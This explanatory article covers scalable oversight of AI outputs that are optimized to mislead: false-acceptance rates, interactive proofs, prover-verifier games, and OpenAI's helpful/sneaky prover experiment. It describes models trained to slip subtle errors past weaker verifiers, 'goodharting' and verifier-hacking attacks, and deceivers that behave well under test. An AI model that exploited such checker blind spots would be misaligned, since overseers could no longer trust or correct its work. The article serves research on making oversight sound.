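# Overseeing AI outputs that are optimized to mislead: sneaky provers and other experiments

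## Honest mistakes and errors made to pass inspection

At its simplest, overseeing an AI system means deciding whether to accept its output. A programmer merges a patch that a language model wrote, or sends it back. A reader trusts a model's summary or checks the original document. A small model scores a larger model's solutions, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Whoever or whatever makes the decision is the overseer. The decision recurs throughout a system's life. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists audits before deployment, monitoring during use and the investigation of incidents afterwards.

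Oversight is easy when the overseer could have done the work unaided and hard otherwise. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a user who receives an argument, perhaps a long derivation, that the user could never have produced. Reading the argument does not settle whether to accept its conclusion. Such an overseer can still catch some errors, and many proposals for supervising strong models rest on the hypothesis that judging a solution is easier than finding one, as *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) observes. But a weaker judge will miss other errors, and if another model does the judging, someone must still check that model. Developers of the most advanced models increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, even for safety evaluations, and *The 2026 Singapore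 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight.

Which errors get through depends a good deal on how the errors arose.

### Three sources of wrong output

An honest mistake is a wrong output from a model that was trying to be right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a human example, in which a referee makes a bad call because he mistakenly believes that a bribe took place. Honest mistakes occur where the model lacks knowledge, which is not necessarily where the overseer is inattentive. Some still go undetected, by luck or because the model and overseer share a misconception.

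Training on human approval can reinforce errors that people don't notice. Suppose a company asks people to rate a model's answers and trains the model to give answers like the ones they rate highly. The model learns to avoid mistakes that raters spot, but it is rewarded for wrong answers that look right. After enough rounds, the blatant errors are mostly gone and the unnoticed ones remain. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the model knowing what a rater is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI systems that do safety research. It predicts that even if none of them is scheming, their mistakes will cluster among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The prediction is based on how the training works, and experiments have to test whether it holds for ordinary training on human approval.

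Finally, an error can be deliberate. A tester might insert a bug into working code, or an experimenter might instruct a model to defend a false answer. In the case that worries safety researchers most, a model misleads its overseer to pursue an aim of its own. Most laboratory evidence comes from cases like the first two, where the intent is a human's regardless of what the model is thinking.

An error produced by training for approval can look the same as a deliberate one to an overseer who sees only the output. If a reviewer never tests a program on an empty list, a saboteur will put the bug in that case, and training that rewards whatever the reviewer passes will eventually produce a bug there too. Intent makes more difference to what happens next. A deliberate deceiver can prepare for follow-up questions, behave well when it suspects a test, and save the error for when it will do the most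 damage. Training for approval does not by itself select for any of these behaviors.

Errors with different origins can also differ inside the model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. It did no better than guessing on errors that came from ordinary approval training. A detector for sabotage may therefore fail to catch errors that nobody planned.

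Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as "deception". *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) uses a functional definition: an output deceives if it leads the receiver to a false belief, the receiver acts on that belief, and the action benefits the system that produced the output. This definition doesn't require intent, so an error that a model learned by being trained for approval can qualify. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, reserves "lying" for falsehoods stated knowingly, so the same error might not count as lying. The term "optimized error" avoids the dispute because it covers any wrong output that a person or a process selected, trained or wrote so that an overseer would accept it, with or without intent.

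### What an error rate measures

The basic measurement is the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts as correct.

An overseer's accuracy can hide how often it accepts wrong answers. Someone who approves everything from a model that is right 90% of the time has an accuracy of 90% and a false-acceptance rate of 100%. Real checkers can also err mostly on wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check their own answers to questions about medical images, found that the odds of a checking error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Other checkers lean towards rejection. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi, reports that a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A language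 model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong depends on the model as well as the overseer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right nine times in ten, about 0.6% of accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right one time in ten, about 31% are wrong (0.9 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05)).

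Computer scientists have a stricter vocabulary for the same concern. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, described an exchange between a prover of unlimited power and a verifier with limited time. They asked two things of it. When the statement is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier should accept with overwhelming probability; this property is now called completeness. When the statement is false, no strategy by any prover should have more than a negligible chance of getting it accepted; this is soundness. The verifier need not trust the prover or know how it works. It need only trust the randomness of its own coin tosses. (A later line of work, beginning with Anil and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, has neural networks play the two parts.)

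An overseer accepts a wrong output z with some probability a(z). A measured false-acceptance rate is the average of a(z) over the wrong outputs in the test, whereas soundness limits the largest a(z) that any prover can reach. A low measured rate therefore doesn't establish soundness, because the average can be tiny even when a(z) is 1 for some wrong output.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organizer who wants to know whether a proposed schedule has conflicts and can check its requirements one at a time against fixed records. Suppose, to add numbers to their example, that there are 20 requirements. If the organizer checks ten at random, any schedule with a conflict fails at least half the time, even if it was designed to pass. If the organizer checks the same ten every time, a generator built to pass those checks can put every conflict in the other ten, and the organizer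 catches none. A test on schedules that each contain one accidental slip, equally likely to fall anywhere, would miss this difference, because both methods would catch half of the slips.

For informal work such as essays or code, nobody can prove such a ceiling, so researchers settle for approximations. Kirchner and colleagues require soundness only against provers from the same model family as the one whose answers the overseer wants to use, and they concede that there is no simple way to test a verifier against all of these provers. A successful attack shows that the verifier is unsound, but an attack can also fail just because it was weak.

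Gupta and Joshi also distinguish between random and systematic errors. A checker's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model in training can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, so two checkers with the same 5% error rate can differ greatly in reliability when a model is trained against them. Nearly all the error rates in their survey come from fixed collections of outputs. They think such audits may understate how often a model in training would find errors to exploit, though they add that no one has measured this directly.

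### A checker that misses one wrong answer in twenty

Selection alone can greatly raise the chance that a wrong answer passes inspection. Suppose a checker misses 5% of ordinary wrong answers. A generator draws n independent wrong answers to a question, finds out which ones would pass, and submits one of those. The checker would catch all n with probability 0.95^n, so the generator succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^n. That is 5% for one draw, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. The success rate rises even though the checker hasn't changed and every candidate is the same kind of ordinary mistake used to measure the 5%.

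The generator need not be hostile, either. To get better results from a model, people often let it retry until its answer passes some check, such as a set of unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones). On a problem the model cannot solve, this loop does the same thing as the generator in the example. On a problem the model solves one time in ten, with the checker described earlier, 31% of accepted answers are wrong. Further attempts make it more likely that some answer is accepted, but they do not reduce that share. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false acceptances limit how accurate such retrying can be, however much computing power is used.

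In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people re-check mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They found that 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong when two attempts were enough to pass the verifier, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. These are shares of accepted solutions, not false-acceptance rates, and the problems that needed more attempts were also harder, which could explain much of the rise. Two language models re-checked the solutions that took five to eight attempts and judged 24% and 13% of them wrong, so each model missed at least half of the wrong solutions that people found.

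The formula makes two assumptions, and both can fail.

It assumes, first, that the draws are independent and that the checker has the same 5% chance of missing each wrong answer. But a checker may miss nearly all wrong answers on some tasks and catch most of them on others, so a second attempt at the same task will usually get the same result as the first. The table compares three checkers that all miss 5% of wrong answers on average.

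| Where the checker's misses fall | 1 draw | 10 draws | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all tasks | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% on half the tasks, none on the other half | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| Everything on 5% of tasks, nothing elsewhere | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the same effect for correct answers. One small model solved an average problem on 27% of attempts. If all problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The measured rates for individual problems gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack on a software benchmark's tests that shows a similar pattern. A single attempt got a known-incorrect patch through on 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts raised this to 28.5%.

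But correlation also hurts the overseer by making extra checkers less useful. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, were worth about two independent votes. Dependence between draws can also help the generator. If it learns something from each rejection, its later draws have a better than 5% chance of passing, and the formula's estimate is too low.

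The second assumption is that the generator knows what the checker accepts. Without that knowledge, it can draw fifty wrong answers but must still pick one blindly, with a 5% chance of passing. The generator may learn what passes by running the checker freely before submitting, or by using a model similar enough to the checker to predict its verdicts. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the latter happened in their experiment, where a verifier as large as the prover failed to become more robust with training. The generator can also learn from training on the checker's verdicts, since each reward carries a little information about what passes. An overseer can prevent some of this learning by limiting the number of attempts, keeping the tests secret or choosing them at random, but none of these helps much once a model has trained against the same blind spots.

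### How experiments put a number on it

Nobody can measure a false-acceptance rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows which accepted outputs are wrong. Experimenters get around this by choosing tasks with known correct answers (ground truth) and limiting the overseer's time or expertise. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program. They scored the passage verdicts against answers that several people had settled on without a time limit, and the program verdicts against an average of 34 tests per problem. In other studies the overseer lacks expertise instead of time. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses this arrangement, known as sandwiching, in which a non-expert supervises the model and experts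 supply the standard for judging the result.

The time limit is an imperfect stand-in for a lack of understanding. A person given 45 seconds for a school problem could find the flaw in five minutes, but a person facing an argument beyond their understanding could not find it even in a week. The results carry over only if people miss similar flaws when they are rushed and when they don't understand the argument, and there is little reason to be sure that they do.

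An experiment can measure how much worse optimized errors are only if the same overseers also judge ordinary mistakes on the same task. This is hard to arrange because a model may fail on different questions after further training. Wen and colleagues therefore computed false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

In some experiments, researchers create or request errors deliberately. In prover-verifier games, they reward a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that a smaller model accepts. They also plant bugs in correct code and false statements in accurate summaries, or assign an adviser or debater the wrong answer to defend. In other experiments, researchers don't ask for anything false. They reward a model for gaining the approval of people or an automatic grader, and count how many of its wrong answers pass.

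## The prover-verifier game and what it guarantees

In the interactive proofs of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, a person designs the verifier's test and proves that false statements almost never pass it. Nobody knows how to write such a test for most of what people ask of AI systems. In a prover-verifier game, researchers train neural networks against each other in the hope that the networks will find such a test.

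### Checking a factorization

A prover can support the claim that 91 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, by giving the factors 7 and 13. The verifier multiplies them, gets 91 and accepts. If the prover claims that 97 is composite, no pair of smaller whole numbers will pass, because 97 is prime. This test is complete, since every composite number has a pair of factors that passes, and sound, since no prime has one. The verifier can also be much weaker than the prover, because multiplying is easy even when the number is large enough to be very hard to factor.

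A verifier that compares only last digits still accepts 7 × 13 for 91, but it also accepts "97 = 9 × 13", because 9 × 13 is 117, which also ends in 7. The false-acceptance rate depends on who supplies the factors. If their last digits are random, only 4 of the 100 combinations pass for 97 (1 × 7, 3 × 9 and the same pairs reversed), so the rate is 4%. A prover rewarded for acceptance can raise it to 100% by learning to use any one of these combinations.

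### Why the verifier should commit first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil and colleagues set up the game for yes-or-no questions. The prover sees the question and sends a message. The verifier sees both and outputs a probability p that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is −log p if the correct answer is yes and −log(1 − p) if it is no. The prover's loss is −log p either way, so it always benefits from a higher p. If the question is whether a number is composite, for example, the players' interests agree when it is composite and conflict when it is prime.

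A strategy in this game is a set of network weights, and the result depends on who chooses first.

Suppose the verifier commits to multiplying the proposed factors, and the prover then picks its best reply. The prover sends real factors for composite numbers, and nothing it sends for primes makes any difference, so the verifier's loss is zero. If the verifier instead commits to comparing last digits, the prover's best reply includes sending 9 × 13 for 97, and the verifier's loss goes up. A verifier chosen to minimize loss against these replies will therefore multiply. The prover isn't rewarded for honesty, but it sends real factors because nothing else convinces a verifier that multiplies.

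This fails if the prover commits first. Anil and colleagues show why with a game in which the answer is a random bit and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either reveal the bit or send a blank. If it commits to revealing the bit, the verifier's best reply is to believe the message. Whenever the bit is 0, the verifier then gives "yes" a probability of zero, and the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover commits to blanks, the verifier can do no better than 50%, so the prover's loss is only −log₂ 0.5 = 1, which makes revealing nothing the better choice.

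The reason applies beyond this example. Whatever the prover's messages, a well-calibrated verifier's probabilities average out to the true share of yes answers. Because −log p penalizes low probabilities more than it rewards high ones, the prover does best when its messages never change the verifier's probability. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

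If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, honest checking is a stable outcome, but so is a useless one in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it. The useless outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The verifier would ignore better messages too, and it would gain nothing by reading the noise.

The verifier must also commit to its strategy before it sees the question. If training could choose the verifier's weights for the number 97 alone, using the known answer, the best weights would always output "no" without checking anything. This "trivial verifier" undermines four of the eight versions of the game that Anil and colleagues consider. The table covers the other four, in which the verifier commits before the question arrives.

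| Who commits first | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | Yes | Nothing, in theory |
| Both at once | No | Yes | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover | No | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |

### Two toy experiments

Anil and colleagues trained small networks on two tasks. One was a version of the bit game with 16 symbols. The prover could not send "1" when the bit was 0 or "0" when it was 1, so a verifier could trust those two symbols. In the other task, FindThePlus, the verifier had to decide whether a plus sign in a 10 × 10 image was blue. It could see only part of the image and relied on the prover's message to decide where to look. For comparison, the researchers trained other verifiers with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the true answer.

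High accuracy during training would not have shown much, because a verifier can score well without checking anything if it picks up on some quirk of the prover's messages that happens to differ between true and false cases. The researchers therefore froze each verifier, then continued training the prover against it and also optimized messages directly to get a yes.

Every verifier still accepted all the true cases. The ones trained in the game accepted no false cases, except that directly optimized messages got about 1% through in FindThePlus. The ones trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false case. (The result tables label this measure "precision", but the captions call it specificity, the share of false cases that the verifier rejects. It has to be specificity, because a verifier that accepts every true case cannot have a precision of zero.)

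When an image had no blue plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and rejected it. Here the verifier's check was sound when training included an adversary and worthless when it didn't. But both tasks have a simple check that the verifier could learn, so the experiments tested whether training would find a protocol already known to exist. The researchers did not solve for the verifier-first equilibrium, which takes a lot of computation to find. Instead, they looked for a Nash equilibrium and used the attacks to test whether it was a good one. Those attacks may have missed false proofs that are hard to find.

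### Helpful and sneaky provers

A yes-or-no question gives the prover something false to argue for whenever the answer is no. But a mathematics problem always has both right and wrong solutions, so a prover rewarded only for acceptance might solve it correctly, and the verifier would then see few convincing errors to learn from. Kirchner and colleagues therefore assign the prover one of two roles, helpful or sneaky, with equal probability.

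Write x for a problem and z for a proposed solution. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. The helpful prover submits h(x) and the sneaky prover s(x). The verifier's loss is

L = ½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

where E is the average over problems, and ℓ is zero when the score equals the correctness and positive otherwise. The role doesn't enter into the label: if the helpful prover gets a problem wrong, the verifier should score that solution 0.

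The prover's reward is r(v, q), where q is 1 if the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it does not. The reward has to meet two conditions:

- Role condition: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that does not.
- Score condition: r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score earns more.

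A reward of 1 + v for solutions that fit the prover's role and 0 for all others meets both conditions. Without the role condition, the sneaky prover could earn a good reward by solving the problem correctly and getting a high score, which would make it a second helpful prover.

In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium (v\*, h\*, s\*), h\* and s\* earn the highest rewards available against v\*, and no other verifier would have a lower loss once the provers had adapted to it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if a prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, (v\*, h\*, s\*) is such an equilibrium if and only if it satisfies completeness and soundness. Completeness means that h\* solves every problem correctly and gets a score of 1, and soundness means that every wrong solution gets a score of 0.

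Completeness and soundness give an equilibrium if the sneaky prover s\* submits any wrong solution to each problem. The helpful prover earns r(1, 1), the maximum, and the sneaky prover earns r(0, 1). By soundness, any other wrong solution would also score 0, and by the role condition, a correct one would earn the sneaky prover less. So neither prover can improve, and neither can the verifier, because its loss is already zero.

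The other direction starts from an equilibrium in which the verifier's loss is zero. If h\* were wrong on some problem, it could increase its reward by switching to a correct solution there, by the role condition. So h\* is always correct, and because the loss is zero, the verifier scores all its solutions 1, which makes the verifier complete. If some wrong solution z to a problem scored above 0, s\* could increase its reward by switching to z on that problem. If s\* currently submits a correct solution there, this follows from the role condition. If it submits a wrong one, that solution must score 0 because the loss is zero, so the gain follows from the score condition. Both cases contradict the assumption of equilibrium, so no such z exists and the verifier is sound.

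### What the theorem assumes

The argument that equilibrium implies soundness starts from a verifier loss of zero, which is possible only if some available verifier is already perfect against the provers' best replies. Anil and colleagues state this assumption, while Kirchner and colleagues use it in their proof without stating it. Suppose that the task is to factor 91 and the verifier can check only whether the product ends in the right digit. The helpful prover submits 7 × 13 and the sneaky prover submits 3 × 27, which is 81. The verifier cannot tell them apart, and under the usual logarithmic loss its best option is to score both at ½. This is also an equilibrium, but it is neither complete nor sound. The game can select a sound check only from those the verifier is already able to run. It is unknown whether a small model could run a perfect check on an essay or a research argument.

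The proof also assumes that the sneaky prover can change its solution to one problem and leave the others alone. A neural network can't do this freely, because the same weights produce all its answers. Suppose there are 1,000 problems, the reward is 1 + v, and only two sneaky provers are available. The first gives wrong solutions to all 1,000 problems, and the verifier scores each of them 0, for a total reward of 1,000. The second solves 999 problems correctly and gives one wrong solution that the verifier scores 1, for a total of 2. Training selects the first, so the verifier's loss is zero and it is never trained on the error it would accept. The second prover is more worrying because, as a deliberate deceiver might, it gives a wrong solution only where the verifier will accept it.

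Both the loss and the reward depend on c, so someone must know the right answers. Kirchner and colleagues used problems with an answer key and call this the easier case. An overseer who needs help judging solutions usually has no key. A check learned on problems with known answers might carry over to problems without them, but the theorem covers only problems from the training distribution. Because c depends only on the final answer, a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer counts as correct.

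Finally, the loss must be exactly zero. Every problem has some probability of appearing, so an average loss of zero means no error on any problem. An average close to zero still allows serious errors on rare problems. A verifier that gives the sneaky prover's wrong solutions a score of 0.99 on one problem in 10,000 adds only about 0.0002 to its average logarithmic loss, and those are exactly the problems a sneaky prover could exploit. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium efficiently. Alternating between training the verifier and the provers can at best find an approximate, local equilibrium.

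### Worst cases and longer exchanges

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, change both the loss and the length of the conversation. They point out that the equivalence in Anil et al.'s game depends on a soundness error of exactly zero. Under that restriction, proofs exist only for problems in the class NP, where every yes answer has a short certificate that a verifier can check quickly. For example, a number's factors certify that it is composite. Interactive proofs allow a small chance of error, which lets a fast verifier that asks several rounds of questions check any problem in the much larger class PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory.

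Once errors are allowed, Hammond and Adam-Day argue, an equilibrium of the original game need not be a valid proof system, and a valid proof system need not be an equilibrium. The trouble comes from averaging over questions. Suppose a verifier must choose between two rules that both accept all true claims:

- Rule A wrongly accepts any false claim 30% of the time, at random.
- Rule B rejects 99% of false claims without fail, but accepts the remaining 1% of them 99% of the time.

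The average logarithmic loss on false claims is about 0.36 for A and 0.05 for B, so training on average loss favours B. But A is the better basis for a proof. The chance that ten independent runs of A all accept a particular false claim is about six in a million, while ten runs of B all accept its worst claims 90% of the time.

Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy is a game called nip, in which the verifier's loss is its worst error on any true claim plus its worst error on any false one. The prover does better when the verifier's worst error is lower on true claims and higher on false ones. They prove that valid proof systems correspond to approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria of this game. Training on a worst case is much harder than training on an average, because the worst case may not be in the data. They suggest adding an adversary that searches for the questions on which the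 verifier does worst, although their experiments used simpler training than the theory calls for.

In one experiment, a verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug into half the programs, changing a median of seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. After eight rounds of training, nip and a variant with two provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Hammond and Adam-Day also sampled each exchange ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time, as a rough measure of the worst case. Most protocols did considerably better than the lone verifier on this measure. But some of the advantage in accuracy came from a weak baseline. The lone verifier's accuracy also rose a lot when they changed the training to stop verifiers from drifting towards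 rejecting everything. They warn that the method "should not – in its current form – be understood as guaranteeing safety."

### Verifiers written by hand

The guarantee is much firmer if a person writes the verifier, proves it sound, and trains only the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a model β-self-proving if, on inputs from a given distribution, it gives an answer and convinces the verifier of it with probability at least β. The verifier has a soundness error s, which means that on any input, no prover can get it to accept a wrong answer with probability greater than s, even with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. The model is therefore correct with probability at least β − s, which is 96% if β is 0.97 and s is 0.01.

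The lecture slides *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) give the example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 92 and 78, the model answers 2 and offers the coefficients −11 and 13 as proof. The verifier checks that 2 divides both numbers and that −11 × 92 + 13 × 78 = 2. Any common divisor of 92 and 78 must also divide that sum, so none is larger than 2. No prover can therefore get a wrong answer accepted.

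A small transformer trained on examples of accepted proofs gave the right divisor 98.8% of the time but proved it only 60.3% of the time, so the verifier rejected a correct answer on 38.5% of inputs. When the training examples included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the share of proved answers rose to 96.7%. The model's weaknesses reduced completeness but never put soundness at risk.

People can also act as the verifier, but they make mistakes even on simple checks. Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to allow for this. Given limits on how often a single check passes a false claim and how often the person gets the check wrong, they bound the chance that a false claim is ever accepted, whatever the model's strategy. Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time and the person carries it out correctly 98%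 of the time. Even if every mistake favours a false claim, its chance of passing ten independent checks is about 0.1% (0.51^10). But if any mistake can cause a true claim to be rejected, its chance of passing all ten may be as low as 82% (0.98^10). Someone still has to justify the limits for each task, which is straightforward for a schedule with fixed requirements but much harder for a long informal argument.

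Amit and colleagues also propose a method in which the model attempts proofs and training reinforces the ones that the verifier accepts. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is widely used to train language models, as an implementation of this method. However, Paradise notes that the verifiers in such training have rarely been provably sound. One possible result Paradise lists is "verifier hacking", in which a model learns to exploit a verifier's mistakes.

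## OpenAI's experiment with helpful and sneaky provers

Anil and colleagues had tried the prover-verifier game on toy tasks, each with a simple check for the verifier to find. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried it on written solutions to school mathematics problems, using language models from the GPT-4 family as both prover and verifier. They hoped that if a strong model learned to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, people would find those solutions easier to check too. They call this ease of checking legibility, and measured it by how accurately and quickly people could judge whether a solution was correct.

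A small model is a convenient substitute for a human overseer because it costs little to run and researchers can vary its size to see what happens as the gap between prover and verifier grows. To check whether it is also a good substitute, the team had people judge the solutions too. The results cover only 2024 models on easy problems, where the overseer was short of time rather than unable to understand the solutions.

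### One round of training

The researchers started with GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems with known answers, and added 100,000 problems produced with ChatGPT. They randomly split the training problems in half between the prover and the verifier, so the two models never trained on the same problem. Both models had already received some light training on mathematical writing. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computing power used to train a model before any specialized training.

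Each round begins with the verifier. It reads a problem and a solution and outputs a score V, which can be any number. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong. Its loss on a pair is

−log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t),

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero. If the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, the loss is 0.13. If they tie, it is 0.69, and if the wrong one scores 2 points higher, it is 2.13. This teaches the verifier to rank solutions to the same problem. It does not set a score above which a solution counts as accepted, which is one reason the experiment gives no false-acceptance rate for the verifier.

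In round 0, all solutions come from the prover as it was before the game, so every wrong one is an honest mistake. In later rounds, solutions from previous rounds' provers replace some of these. Each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A single model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover. For each problem, the training program picks a role at random and writes it into the prompt. The helpful prompt asks for a detailed explanation of every step. The sneaky prompt adds a "dishonest mode", presented as a study aid, which asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer and forbids the model to point it out. The sneaky prompt doesn't include the correct answer. Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled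 Prover-Verifier Games* that a sneaky prover in this position must implicitly solve the problem to avoid the correct answer.

In the main run, a round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. Both models then went back to their starting weights, and only the collected solutions carried over. If a trick fooled the verifier in one round, the next verifier trained on examples of it labelled as wrong, so the sneaky prover had to find a new one.

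### Why the stricter reward trained worse

The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem in one role. The training program subtracts the batch's average score from each solution's score to give a relative score, V′. The reward that worked best, which Kirchner and colleagues call Signed Relative Convincingness, is

R = (2c − 1)(2h − 1)V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise.

As before, c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and h is 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role. Each bracket equals 1 or −1, and their product is 1 exactly when the solution fits the role. A solution with an above-average score therefore gets V′ if it fits the role and −V′ if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1, even if it fits the role.

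They also tried a reward closer to the theory, Correctness-Gated Convincingness. It gives a solution its full score V if the solution fits the prover's role, and a fixed −2 otherwise. The table applies both rewards to an invented batch of four solutions with an average score of 1.

| Solution | Score | Signed reward, helpful | Signed reward, sneaky | Gated reward, helpful | Gated reward, sneaky |
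|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| B, wrong | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −2.0 | 1.4 |
| C, correct | 0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| D, wrong | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Under the signed reward, the helpful prover earns more for the wrong solution B than for the correct solution C. This breaks the role condition of the equilibrium theorem, which requires C to earn more. The gated reward meets the condition as long as no score falls below the penalty, but it trained worse. With the signed reward, the sneaky prover needed more steps to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. With the gated reward, it needed fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1, and the number did not start to rise until round 5.

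The researchers suspect that writing style was the cause. Under the gated reward, the sneaky prover gains a lot just by being wrong. In the table, switching from A to D raises its reward from −2 to 0, even though D is the least convincing of the four solutions. In training, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly while its scores rose more slowly, and its style could drift away from the helpful prover's.

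Suppose the helpful prover starts writing short numbered steps and the sneaky prover starts writing long paragraphs. In the next verifier's training data, most of the numbered solutions are then correct and most of the long ones are wrong. The verifier can do well by looking at the layout without checking any arithmetic, so the next sneaky prover can fool it just by numbering its steps.

To see how distinct the two styles were, the researchers trained a very small model to tell whether a solution came from the helpful or the sneaky role, and repeated this for every 400 steps of prover training. They scored it by the chance that it ranked a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. With the signed reward, the score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With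 the gated reward, the roles were easy to tell apart throughout training.

This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the verifiers relied on style. Tuning may also have played a part, because the team chose the mixture of old and new solutions by checking whether robustness rose from round to round under the signed reward, then used the same mixture for the gated reward. Still, if deliberately produced errors share a superficial feature, any overseer that learns from them can learn that feature and miss errors without it.

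### How hard the verifiers were to fool

The rising number of steps in the main run does not by itself show that the verifier improved, because the helpful and sneaky provers share their weights, which may have slowed the sneaky prover down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers that played only the sneaky role against the verifier from each round.

They used three attacks. Two used the signed and gated rewards, and succeeded when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third rewarded the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was correct, and succeeded when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. The researchers call this attack "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it.

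| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 | The signed-reward and score-only attacks still succeeded until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 training steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust, and solutions were accurate but hard to read |

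With the smallest verifier, one solution to a problem about people's ages begins with repeated promises to define "useful concepts", followed by the claim that "Aliya is 3 dollars" and an answer of 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check a solution. With the largest verifier, the prover may have been able to predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

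The verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute gives the most direct evidence of how optimized errors differ from honest mistakes. In round 0, it had learned only from honest mistakes, and at least one attack got past it. From round 1 onwards, its training data included solutions from earlier sneaky provers, and no attack got past it. Its starting weights and amount of training stayed the same, so the change in data is the likely reason. Tuning doesn't explain the result either, because the researchers tuned the mixture on the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

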